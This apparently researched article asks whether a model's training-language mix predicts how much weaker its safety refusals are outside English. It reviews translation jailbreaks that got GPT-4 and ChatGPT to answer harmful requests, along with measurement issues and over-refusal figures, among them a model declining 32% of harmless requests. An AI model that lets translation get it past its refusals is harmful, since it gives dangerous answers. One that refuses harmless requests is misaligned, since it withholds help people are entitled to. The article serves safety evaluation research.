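# Disclosed language composition as a predictor of cross-lingual gaps in safety training

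## The claim that scarce training text explains weak safety

Developers train large language models to decline harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Most of that training is in English, but the models also work in dozens of other languages. Researchers have repeatedly found that a request a model declines in English can get a harmful answer when translated, often most easily into languages with little written material online.

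The usual explanation for a model's weak safety in some languages is that it had too little training text in them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists uneven coverage of languages in training text first among the causes. If that is right, anyone who knew how a model's training text divides among languages could tell where its safety is likely to be weak before running any tests.

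### Two stages of training, two language mixes

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of building a model. Developers train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of web pages, books and code, and it learns grammar, facts and whole languages as a result. They measure this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. After pretraining, the model continues whatever text it is given, because developers have not yet trained it to refuse anything.

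After pretraining, further training turns a language model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example requests paired with good answers. In a later stage, often called alignment, they score alternative answers to the same request and train the model to favour the higher-scoring ones. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

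Each training stage has its own data and therefore its own language composition, the share or token count of each language in its text. The stages can differ widely, as they do in Apertus, a family of models that Swiss institutions released in 2025 with their training data open to inspection. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes pretraining on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data outside English. Later training covered 149 languages and included roughly four million fine-tuning examples, about 30% of them from a single conversational dataset in eight languages. Romansh, which has some 60,000 speakers, got about 46,000 examples, six times as many as the dedicated set for African languages. The team chose these proportions, and nobody could have inferred them from the pretraining mix. Safety data can be narrower still, since most safety work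 "focuses almost exclusively on English" (Hernández-Cano et al., 2025).

So the question of how much Swahili a model trained on has at least two answers, and "scarce training text" can mean either.

### Where the claim came from

The current form of the claim dates from October 2023, when two studies tested OpenAI's models. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of harmful requests in at least one of four languages with little training data, compared with under 1% in English. In Zulu, the worst of the four, the figure was 53%. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT in 30 languages and found that the average share of unsafe answers was about 11% in the languages with the most data and 55% in those with the least. In a larger test on ten languages,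 unsafe answers were about three times as likely in the languages with the least data as in those with the most.

Yong and colleagues blamed "linguistic inequality of safety training data". Deng and colleagues wrote that a model learns its languages in pretraining and that later safety tuning fails to regulate them properly. Both teams described a mismatch, in which the model has had enough Zulu text to write usable instructions but too little safety training to refuse in Zulu. This is not quite the claim people now tend to repeat, that scarce training text explains weak safety. Scarce pretraining text alone ought to make a model worse at everything in a language, including harmful answers.

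If the mismatch account is right, the danger could peak in languages the model handles passably and then fall as training text gets scarcer, rather than rise steadily. GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani weakly suggest this pattern. About two-thirds were neither unsafe nor refusals, and only 29% and 16%, respectively, were unsafe. The evidence is weak because OpenAI had not published what GPT-4 trained on. Yong and colleagues said they had shown how the attack works but not why.

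Because of that secrecy, neither team could sort languages by how much of each was in the tested model's training text, so both sorted them by how much data exists in each language. Deng and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and counted languages above 1% as high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% as medium and those below 0.1% as low. Yong and colleagues used the six classes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which are based on how many labelled datasets two research catalogues listed for each language and how many Wikipedia pages it had. Groupings like these are called resource tiers.

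The two studies do not always place a language in the same tier. Bengali is low-resource in one and medium-resource in the other, while Arabic and Hindi are medium-resource in one and high-resource in the other. A low-resource language is, loosely, one with little digital text or few annotated datasets, but researchers use different cutoffs. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found limited consensus on its meaning. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but some papers used the number of speakers or the lack of basic software tools.

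A bigger problem is that a developer can depart from the web's proportions on purpose. Deng and colleagues also tested SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asia. It answered 6% of harmful requests unsafely in Javanese, 26% in Bengali and 30% in Swahili. By share of the web all three are low-resource, but Javanese was one of the languages its developers had trained it on specifically. An evaluator with only the web tiers would have expected much the same from all three, and one who knew the model's own mix would have had reason to expect better from Javanese. (The developers had added Javanese both in pretraining and in fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot tell us which stage mattered.)

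### What evaluators count

The unsafe-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the "attack" is just a translated question. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. Outside English, the two rates often don't add up to 100%. Yong and colleagues labelled 53% of GPT-4's answers to harmful requests in Zulu as harmful and 17% as refusals. The other 30% were neither, such as gibberish or a translation of the request into English with no attempt to answer it. Subtracting the unsafe-answer rate from 100% would give a refusal rate of 47% instead of 17%.

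Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, should be reported beside the unsafe-answer rate because a model that refused everything would give no unsafe answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models in up to 60 languages with harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of the translated harmful requests in one of the two test sets, and refused 32% of the harmless ones. The true over-refusal rate may be lower, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

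To compare languages, write U(l) for a model's unsafe-answer rate in language l. The safety gap is then

G(l) = U(l) − U(English),

with both rates measured on the same requests. In the ten-language test by Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT answered 28.25% of harmful requests unsafely in Bengali and 0.63% in English, so its safety gap in Bengali was 27.62 percentage points. Subtracting the English rate separates a language problem from general laxity. A model that answers half of all harmful requests in every language is dangerous, but its safety gap is zero.

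The gap can also be negative, but this does not always mean the model is safer in the other language. Vicuna, a model with no safety tuning of its own, gave unsafe answers to 57% of requests in English and 23% in Bengali. About three-quarters of its Bengali answers were incoherent or irrelevant.

### Four tests of "predicts"

The claim that language composition predicts the safety gap could mean several things, so it helps to split it into four tests, some much easier to pass than others.

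The ordering test looks inside a single model. Rank its languages by how much training text each had, rank them again by safety gap, and ask whether the languages with less text have the larger gaps. The standard summary is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the two orderings match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Here is an invented model with five languages besides English, ranked from largest to smallest in both columns:

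| Language | Share of pretraining text | Rank by share | Safety gap (points) | Rank by gap | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 2% | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.5% | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0.1% | 4 | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 0.02% | 5 | 12 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 36. For n languages, Spearman's formula multiplies that sum by 6, divides by n(n² − 1) and subtracts the result from 1. With five languages this gives 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. The result is negative because languages with more text tend to have smaller gaps, as expected if the claim is true. It is not −1 because two neighbouring pairs (B and C, D and E) are the wrong way round.

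Five languages have 120 possible orders, and eight of those would give a correlation of −0.8 or stronger, so chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in fifteen. Rank correlation also ignores how far apart the gaps are, so swapping B and C, whose gaps differ by 2 points, weakens it exactly as much as swapping D and E, whose gaps differ by 8.

The 2023 results fit the claim less well than their averages suggest. In the ten-language test, ChatGPT's average unsafe-answer rate rose from 4% in the high tier to 11% in the medium tier and 15% in the low tier. But the rate was 7.94% in both Vietnamese, a high-tier language, and Swahili, a low-tier one, and more than twice that in Thai, a medium-tier one. Without Bengali, the low tier's average drops to about 8%, below the medium tier's. GPT-4's results fit the claim better, since its unsafe-answer rate was higher in each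 of the three low-tier languages than in any other language.

The added-value test is whether a model's own composition helps an evaluator predict the gaps better than free public proxies, such as Common Crawl shares and the classes of Joshi and colleagues. If a developer pretrains mostly on web pages and leaves their proportions alone, its composition will rank languages in nearly the same order as Common Crawl. Disclosed figures could then pass the ordering test and still add nothing useful. To run the added-value test, an evaluator predicts the gaps from the public proxy alone, then adds the model's composition and checks whether the errors shrink. The informative languages are those whose share the developer has changed from their share of the web, as SeaLLM's developer did with Javanese. Any case for a legal duty to disclose composition depends heavily on this test.

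The cross-model test checks whether a relation found in one model holds in others. Evaluators need a rule derived from older models that they can apply to a new one, but there is already reason to doubt that a single rule will work for every model. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that 22 of 61 model configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages, though 16 of the 22 were versions of one family, Grok, so the count overstates how widespread the reversal is.

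Comparing models also requires choosing between a language's share of the pretraining data and its token count. Within one model, both measures rank languages in the same order, but across models they may not. One percent of Apertus's 15 trillion tokens is 150 billion, whereas one percent of a corpus a tenth that size is 15 billion. It is not obvious which measure should predict safety, if either does.

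The last test, intervention, is whether the gap changes when a developer changes the composition. A correlation cannot settle this, because languages with little text on the web also tend to lack safety examples, annotators and good translation tools. Any of these could cause the gap, even if it correlates with the amount of pretraining text. A clean trial would train two models that differ only in one language's share of the text, then compare their gaps in that language. This is very expensive at the pretraining stage. Changing the mix of safety examples costs far less, but it tests the other meaning of "scarce training text", a shortage of safety examples.

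Not everyone needs all four tests. An evaluator deciding which languages to test can use a predictor without knowing why it works. A developer deciding whether to pay for more Swahili text most needs the intervention test, because even a strong correlation would not establish that buying the text would make the model safer.

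## Establishing how much of each language a model was trained on

All four tests require a figure for how much text in each language a model was trained on. The quality of the figure an evaluator can get depends on what the developer has published.

The best source for a model's language composition is the training data itself. This data is available for only a few large models, including Apertus and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family. For these models, an evaluator can obtain the text and measure how much of it is in each language.

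The next best source is a table in a technical report. *TokEval* (2026), a study of tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), gives one for its small test models. It lists 30 languages, from Russian at 18% of the training text to Tamil at 0.1%. Reports on larger models can be much vaguer. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on open models of up to a trillion parameters, puts multilingual data at 4% of the pretraining text and divides it only by language family, with about 50% Romance, 10% Germanic, 3% Slavic and the rest in a single remaining category. An evaluator can work out that Russian, Polish, Ukrainian and Czech together made up about 0.12% of the corpus, but not how much was Hindi or Japanese.

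That Slavic share is tiny, even though Russian is one of the largest languages on the web. The developers had found that lower-quality Slavic, Arabic and Japanese text could hurt the model's English and Chinese scores. The added-value test depends on departures like this from the web's proportions.

Some developers give only a rough total for non-English text and a count of languages. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) quotes Meta's description of Llama 3's training data as more than 5% non-English text in over 30 languages. That averages about 0.17% per language, but the description doesn't specify which languages got more. For many commercial models, developers disclose nothing about language composition, although EU law now requires a public summary of training content.

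### Estimates for Apertus and Olmo 3

Hernández-Cano and colleagues list the tokens available from each dataset at each of five pretraining stages. Their breakdown by language counts documents, so an evaluator has to estimate the number of tokens in each language.

In the first stage of Apertus's training, the data pool held 8.6 trillion tokens, of which 3.6 trillion (41%) came from non-English web pages. By the last stage, the non-English web share was 33%. If training sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, the larger version of Apertus was trained on about 5.8 trillion tokens of non-English web text, 8.4 trillion of English web text and 0.8 trillion of other material, mostly code and mathematics. The smaller version skipped the second stage, but its figures are almost the same.

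An evaluator then has to divide the 5.8 trillion among languages. This text came from FineWeb-2, a public corpus that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl (*FineWeb2*, 2025). The Apertus team kept the languages in their natural proportions, so a language's share of FineWeb-2 should be close to its share of Apertus's non-English text. That share can be measured by number of documents or by size in bytes. Multiplying each share by 5.8 trillion gives the two ends of the ranges below.

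| Language | Share of FineWeb-2 documents | Share of FineWeb-2 bytes | Estimated tokens in Apertus (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | not included | not included | 8,400 |
| Russian | 13.3% | 29% | 770–1,690 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 12.7% | 12% | 700–730 |
| Italian | 4.8% | 3.7% | 210–280 |
| Standard Arabic | 1.26% | 1.5% | 73–85 |
| Korean | 1.27% | 1.1% | 62–74 |
| Vietnamese | 0.89% | 1.6% | 52–93 |
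| Thai | 0.79% | 1.4% | 46–81 |
| Hindi | 0.45% | 0.60% | 26–35 |
| Bengali | 0.31% | 0.44% | 18–25 |
| Swahili | 0.024% | 0.015% | 0.9–1.4 |
| Amharic | 0.009% | 0.012% | 0.5–0.7 |
| Yoruba, Zulu | not listed | under 0.012% each | under 0.7 each |

The table gives only upper limits for Yoruba and Zulu because Penedo and colleagues give sizes for the 80 largest languages, and neither is among them. Each must therefore have less text than Central Kurdish, the smallest on the list. The table also shows that languages in the same resource tier can have very different amounts of text. Deng and colleagues counted both Bengali and Swahili as low-resource, but FineWeb-2 has 13 times as many documents and 28 times as many bytes in Bengali as in Swahili.

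The token column is more reliable for ordering languages than for absolute amounts. FineWeb-2 has 570 million words of Swahili. For less common languages such as Swahili, the Apertus team used a random third of the documents in the first three stages, and the model trained on that third about 1.4 times on average. At two tokens per word (an assumption), that makes roughly half a billion tokens, around half of the estimate in the table. The published totals also conflict. Hernández-Cano and colleagues count 47 trillion tokens in FineWeb-2 before removing sites that opt out of AI training, while Penedo and colleagues put the corpus at 20 terabytes, which is less than half a byte per token. Both totals can be right only if the first includes repeated copies.

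Because the team kept the web's language proportions, Apertus can be used for the ordering test, but on its own it can hardly show whether a disclosure improves on predictions made from public proxies.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, and the rest mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopedias. The developers used a language classifier to keep only web pages with English text, filtered the PDFs for English too, and included only the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia. By this description, Vietnamese and Zulu both have a share of about zero, so an evaluator cannot use the disclosed mix to rank such languages. To rank them, someone has to search the supposedly English data for text in other languages that the filters missed.

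### Choices behind a single figure

Even with full disclosure, an evaluator has to choose between measuring a language by its share of the training data and by its token count. A 0.1% share is 15 billion tokens in Apertus but about 6 billion in Olmo 3. Token count should predict behaviour better if a model needs some minimum amount of Swahili before it can follow a request, while share should predict it better if languages compete for the model's limited capacity. Evaluators can easily record both. Apertus was also trained on over ten thousand times as much English as Amharic, so any analysis that goes beyond ranks should use logarithms to keep the few largest languages from dominating the result.

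A language's measured share also depends on the unit. Russian makes up 13% of FineWeb-2 by documents and 29% by bytes, partly because the standard text encoding uses two bytes for a Cyrillic letter and one for a basic Latin letter. Differences in document length add to the distortion. In the *TokEval* mix, Russian was 54% of the non-English bytes, compared with 33% across the same 30 languages in the source corpus, while Chinese was 4%, compared with 12%. Token counts can also distort the shares, since a tokenizer may split a sentence into many more pieces in one language than in another.

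A language's share of the training data depends on whether the total includes code and mathematics. Non-English text made up 33% of the full *TokEval* mix, but nearly 48% with code and mathematics excluded. Code also often contains English in its comments and variable names. It seems best to report code separately and calculate language shares from the remaining text.

Developers often train on scarce text several times, so 100 million tokens of a language might be 10 million distinct tokens repeated ten times. In one version of their pipeline, Penedo and colleagues repeat documents up to ten times. They choose the number of repeats based on how well documents with a similar number of copies pass their quality filters. Repeated text helps a model less than new text does, and the Olmo 3 team avoided using any source more than about four to seven times. A useful disclosure would give the amount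 of distinct text and the number of passes.

Translated and synthetic text should also be listed separately. The last stage of Apertus's pretraining included 21 billion tokens of translation pairs, which give the same content in two languages. Machine-translated text can teach a model vocabulary and grammar, but it contains little of what people in a country write about, including local slurs or extremist groups that a safety test might mention.

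Finally, the amount of each language depends on the training stage. The Apertus team gathered about 214 million tokens of Romansh but left them out of pretraining, so a pretraining table would omit the Romansh used in fine-tuning. It also wouldn't show which languages the safety examples were in.

### Errors in the counts

Developers identify the language of billions of web pages with a classifier, which looks at short sequences of letters and predicts the language with a confidence score. If the classifier has no label for a language, it assigns those pages to another language or the developer discards them. The Olmo 3 team used a classifier with 176 labels, while Penedo and colleagues used one with 1,880.

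The amount of text counted for a language depends partly on how confident a corpus's builders require the language label to be, and their choice of cutoff can change the count severalfold. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on text selected at different cutoffs and found that a cutoff of about 0.3 worked best for Swahili, which removed almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili. For Arabic and Russian, the best cutoff was above 0.8.

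Language classification errors affect small languages most. If a classifier mislabeled one in 10,000 of 700 million Russian pages as a small related language, it would add 70,000 false pages to that language's corpus, which may be more than the number of real ones. Penedo and colleagues report that false pages from a larger related language sometimes make up over 90% of a small language's corpus. About a third of their roughly 1,900 language corpora had estimated contamination above 10%, and they filtered these again using lists of words distinctive to each language.

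Some language counts are still hard to take at face value. FineWeb-2 has more bytes labeled as Middle High German, a medieval language, than as Swahili. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list 20.6 million Croatian documents in the version of FineWeb-2 they used, whereas Penedo and colleagues list 6.2 million, yet their counts of Bosnian, which is almost the same language, differ by only about 10%. Better benchmarks should help, and Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) now tests language classifiers on real web text in 109 languages.

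Correctly labeled text isn't always useful. In 70% of FineWeb-2's combinations of language and script, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Only 203 of the 1,868 combinations have at least 10,000 documents. A model can therefore be trained on a language without seeing an ordinary conversation in it, let alone a request for help with a crime.

In the reverse error, data labelled English contains text in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, argued that this text partly explains the abilities of supposedly English models in other languages. If just 0.1% of Olmo 3's web text were in other languages, that would be 4.5 billion tokens, at least three times the estimate for Swahili in Apertus. Most of it would probably be in widely used languages,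 so an evaluator should not assume that Olmo 3 has had no exposure to those languages.

Counting common words is a low-effort way to rank these remaining languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) applies this method to Dolma, the corpus behind earlier Olmo models. For each language, the researchers picked four very common words that seldom occur in other languages and counted how often pairs of them appeared in the corpus. French ranks well above Ukrainian, but the counts can't be converted into token totals.

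### Related languages

The amount of training text in a language can also understate what a model has learned about it. Related languages share words, grammar and often a script, so a model can apply patterns from one to another, which is called cross-lingual transfer. Egyptian Arabic has 2.9 gigabytes of text in FineWeb-2, slightly less than Swahili, but training on the whole corpus also includes 294 gigabytes of Standard Arabic. Neither Swahili nor Zulu has a related language with that much text in the corpus.

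One rough correction is to add in other languages at a discount:

E(l) = T(l) + Σ s(l, k) · T(k), summed over the other languages k,

where T is the amount of text in a language and s is a similarity between 0 and 1. With a similarity of 0.5 to Standard Arabic alone, Egyptian Arabic's effective exposure rises from 2.9 to about 150 gigabytes. The trouble is that nobody knows the right similarities, and with enough freedom to choose them an evaluator could make composition fit almost any pattern of safety gaps. The weights should come from linguistic data and be fixed before anyone looks at the safety results. It is also unclear which way the correction should push the prediction: on the mismatch account, extra exposure might help a model write harmful instructions without helping it refuse.

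### Public stand-ins

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's language composition, evaluators usually use web statistics instead. Common Crawl publishes the share of its pages in each language, based on a classifier's first guess for each page. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* reports that 122 language codes each had under 0.1% of a 2026 crawl. Deng and colleagues classify languages below 0.1% as low-resource, so their lowest tier includes most of the languages an evaluator might worry about.

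Other measures of the web disagree. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026. About 40% of the Common Crawl documents that Penedo and colleagues started from passed an English filter, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* gives English only 20% of web pages. Some of the disagreement arises because some measures count sites and others count pages, but the order of languages also differs. Hindi is third among non-English languages in the OBDILCI figures and 30th by documents in FineWeb-2. An evaluator using the OBDILCI ranking might skip Hindi as well covered, while one using the FineWeb-2 ranking might test it early.

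Web figures are also a poor guide to the balance between English and other languages in a model's training data. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates that the English counterpart of FineWeb-2 has 11.5 trillion words, about 20,000 for every word of Swahili. Apertus's training data has roughly 6,000 to 9,000 English tokens for every Swahili token. Words and tokens aren't strictly comparable, but the Apertus team clearly gave other languages a larger share relative to English than they have on the web.

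The six classes of Joshi and colleagues are cruder, since a single class can hold hundreds of languages, and they reflect the state of research in 2020. They measure the resources available to researchers in a language rather than the amount of text a model was trained on, and those resources may affect safety training as much as pretraining. So even if the classes predict safety gaps well, the amount of pretraining text may not be the reason.

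### Inferring the mix from a tokenizer

Hayase and colleagues found a way to estimate an undisclosed language mix from a model's tokenizer. Many developers of closed models publish the tokenizer so that customers can estimate their costs. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, for tens of thousands of steps. The published tokenizer lists these merges in order, and the order reflects the mix of languages in the sample.

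To use it, an evaluator collects sample text in each candidate language and replays the merges one at a time. At every step, the pair that the tokenizer merged must have been the most common pair in the hidden mix. Writing α for each language's share and c for how often a pair occurs in its sample, this gives

Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(any other pair).

Suppose a tokenizer was trained only on English and Swahili, with these invented counts per thousand bytes: "th" occurs 30 times in English and 2 in Swahili, while "wa" occurs 4 and 24 times. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, the English share α must satisfy 30α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 4α + 24(1 − α), so it is at least 46%. If it later merged a pair with counts of 3 and 23 before one with counts of 12 and 2, English is at most 70%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. Since the samples used for counting never match the hidden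 training text exactly, some inequalities will conflict, and the method looks for the shares that violate them least.

The researchers checked this on tokenizers they had trained themselves. With 112 languages in random proportions, the typical error was about 0.014 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for random guessing and 0.6 for a simpler method that counts how many tokens belong to each language. That is impressive, but it is still larger than Swahili's entire share of Apertus, which is under 0.01%. (The test languages averaged 0.9% each, so errors on very small shares may have been smaller.)

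Accuracy fell sharply when the sample text was of a different kind from the tokenizers' training text. In a test with ten languages, the researchers trained the tokenizers on web pages and used Wikipedia as the sample. The typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points, enough to hide any low-resource language. An evaluator of a commercial model doesn't know what kind of text the developer used, so the real accuracy probably lies between these figures.

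The method's estimates for commercial tokenizers suggest that OpenAI's priorities changed. Non-English text made up an estimated 3.2% of the data used to train the tokenizer that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share, and 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer. In the GPT-4o data, 68 languages each made up at least 0.1%, including Arabic at 1.6% and Hindi at 1.4%. These estimates are some of the best outside evidence on GPT-4, the model in which Yong and colleagues found large safety gaps, but they describe the tokenizer's training data and not the model's pretraining text.

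The language mix of the text used to train a tokenizer can differ greatly from that of the model's pretraining data. For Llama 3, Meta reused an older OpenAI list of merges and added about 28,000 of its own. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 48% of the text behind the additions was non-English, but Meta describes the non-English share of the pretraining data as "more than 5%", which suggests a much lower figure. The tokenizer is an even worse guide for Apertus and Olmo 3, because both models use borrowed ones. Apertus's comes from Mistral. Olmo 3's derives from OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer, which was trained on an estimated 63% code, while code makes up 7% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Before inferring a model's language mix from its tokenizer, an evaluator should check whether the developer trained the tokenizer for that model. The method also fails when a company keeps the tokenizer private,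 as Anthropic has done since Claude 3.

*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) later estimated the pretraining mix without tokenizers, by having models generate random text and using a classifier to measure the proportion of passages in each language. By this estimate, the models it covers trained on a much higher proportion of English than Common Crawl contains. The method has the advantage of examining what the model itself learned, but it needs many samples to measure rare languages. If a language makes up 0.01% of what a model generates, 100,000 passages will contain about ten in that language, and the classifier's mistakes could easily outnumber them. Training after pretraining may also change which languages a model tends to write in, so the method suits base models better than finished assistants.

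## Measuring safety failures language by language

An evaluator who has estimated how much text a model was trained on in each language also needs to measure the model's safety gap in each language. The gap is the unsafe-answer rate in that language minus the rate in English, so anything that shifts the measured rate in Telugu but not in English will look like a difference in safety. Possible causes include a poor translation, a judge model (a language model that labels the answers) that is inaccurate in Telugu, and a tested model that can't parse the question.

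### Matched requests and their translation

Researchers usually give the model the same harmful requests in every language, and most teams write them in English and then translate them. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), a Yoruba linguist corrected drafts from Google Translate. A native speaker translated the Nigerian Pidgin requests from scratch, because Pidgin has no standard spelling and mixes freely with English.

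The team told its translators not to soften anything. A safe model may reasonably answer a softened request, and the answer may be harmless. Softening therefore tends to lower both the refusal rate, which makes the model look less safe, and the unsafe-answer rate, which makes it look safer.

Translation can still lose a request's harmful intent. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a strict audit of machine translations of 296 harmful requests, in which 93.6% to 100% kept their harmful intent, depending on the language. In the worst language, about 19 requests lost it, enough to move a measured rate by up to 6 points. Human translations contain errors too. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had native speakers translate 500 requests into each of 12 South Asian languages. Reviewers checked 720 of these translations and replaced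 28, or about 4%. They checked no more than a fifth of the requests in any language, so the rest probably contain errors at a similar rate.

Translation errors alone are unlikely to produce a large gap. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder it was for models to handle particular requests safely in particular languages.

An accurately translated prompt can still be a poor safety test. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report a joint exercise in which government AI institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two open models in ten languages. Some of the Cantonese requests no longer tested for misuse when annotators judged the answers by Canadian law. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that translation preserves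 some kinds of harm almost intact but distorts or removes others. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that translated English tests also miss harms rooted in local culture.

Researchers can cover local harms and keep requests matched across languages by writing local requests in English and then translating them. Anyanwu's team did this for 228 of its 400 requests, covering topics such as Nigerian elections and ethnic stereotypes. The drawback is that this also changes the English baseline. A model may have had little safety training on Nigerian politics in any language, so its English rate could be worse than on a standard test.

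### How many requests are enough

Suppose a model answers 20 of 200 harmful requests unsafely, a rate of 10%. The simplest 95% confidence interval is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.10 ± 0.042,

or 5.8% to 14.2%. The Wilson interval is more reliable at low rates. For a rate p on n requests, with z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here Wilson's formula gives (0.1096 ± 0.0427) / 1.0192, or 6.6% to 14.9%. The choice of formula matters most in English, where unsafe-answer rates are often close to zero. For a model with no unsafe answers in 100, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator were certain, while Wilson's gives 0% to 3.7%. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) used Wilson's interval for two models that refused all 100 English requests.

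The gap between languages needs its own confidence interval, and testing the same requests in both languages helps narrow it. Suppose the model gave unsafe answers to 20 of 200 requests in the other language and 4 of the same 200 in English, with 3 requests counted in both totals. Then 17 requests got unsafe answers only in the other language and 1 only in English. The gap is (17 − 1)/200, or 8 points, and its standard error is √(18 − 16²/200)/200, or about 2 points. The interval runs from about 4 to 12 points. Halving its width would take about four times as many requests.

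Ranking languages is harder than showing that a gap exists. With 200 requests per language and failure rates near 10%, two languages have to differ by about 6 points before an evaluator can be confident which is worse, assuming failures in the two are independent. If ten languages fall within a few points of each other, their order is mostly noise, and so is any rank correlation with the amount of training text in each language.

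### Judge models

Asking a model 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of 30 languages produces 12,000 answers. Few teams can pay people to read them all, so most use a judge model.

In the joint exercise, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted. In Swahili, the judge also counted far more answers as refusals than the annotators did. Japanese has much more training text than Telugu or Swahili, so an evaluator can't assume that judge errors follow resource tiers.

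Judge errors can create a gap out of nothing. Let U be the true unsafe-answer rate, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

M = sU + f(1 − U).

Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe answers is 10% in both English and Telugu, and a judge catches 90% of them in both. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 10% in Telugu, the measured rates are 9.9% and 18%, a false gap of about 8 points. The false alarms have such a large effect because most answers are safe. If native speakers label a sample of answers in each language, the evaluator can estimate the share of unsafe answers the judge catches (s) and the share of safe answers it wrongly flags (f), then recover the true rate from the measured rate M as (M − f)/(s − f). For Telugu, that is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or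 10%.

Researchers often skip this check where they need it most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that 23 had compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Three of the four papers on safety or toxicity had made no direct check. Ten of the 33 used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. The institutes' follow-up exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two judge models to get more reliable results.

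A judge may also refuse to judge. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, built a test of about 2,000 requests in each of ten African languages, with English versions, and tried out three judges. Even after retries, these are the shares of cases with a harmful request for which each judge returned no label:

| Judge model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 71% |
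| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With Gemini as judge, dropping the unlabelled cases would remove over a third of the African-language cases and hardly any of the English ones. The removed cases probably include many of the worst answers, so the measured gap would be too small. The team chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which avoids this problem but may overrate GPT-5.6 Luna, the highest-scoring model in the main test, which comes from the same developer. The review of 33 papers warns that judges tend to overrate text they generated themselves, and that bias might extend to closely related models.

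Small programs that only detect refusals have similar problems. An existing multilingual detector, not trained on African languages, found few refusals of harmful requests in most of the ten languages. A detector that Azime and colleagues trained on African languages found more refusals in the same answers. So the detector can cause part of an apparent collapse in refusals.

Results also depend on the judge's accuracy and how the labels are defined. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested ten models and had GPT-4o label the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. For a given model and request, all 12 languages got the same label only 12.8% of the time, but much of this inconsistency could come from the judge. In a check of 400 answers, it had labeled 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, an error rate of 12%. Even if a model behaved identically in all 12 languages, random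 errors at that rate would leave only 0.88¹², or about 22%, of requests with matching labels. The judge's instructions also listed "an appropriate refusal" under "safe" while keeping a separate label for refusals, so two equivalent refusals could count as a disagreement. The instructions defined "unsafe" to include factually incorrect answers, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes would count as safety failures.

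### Checks by native speakers

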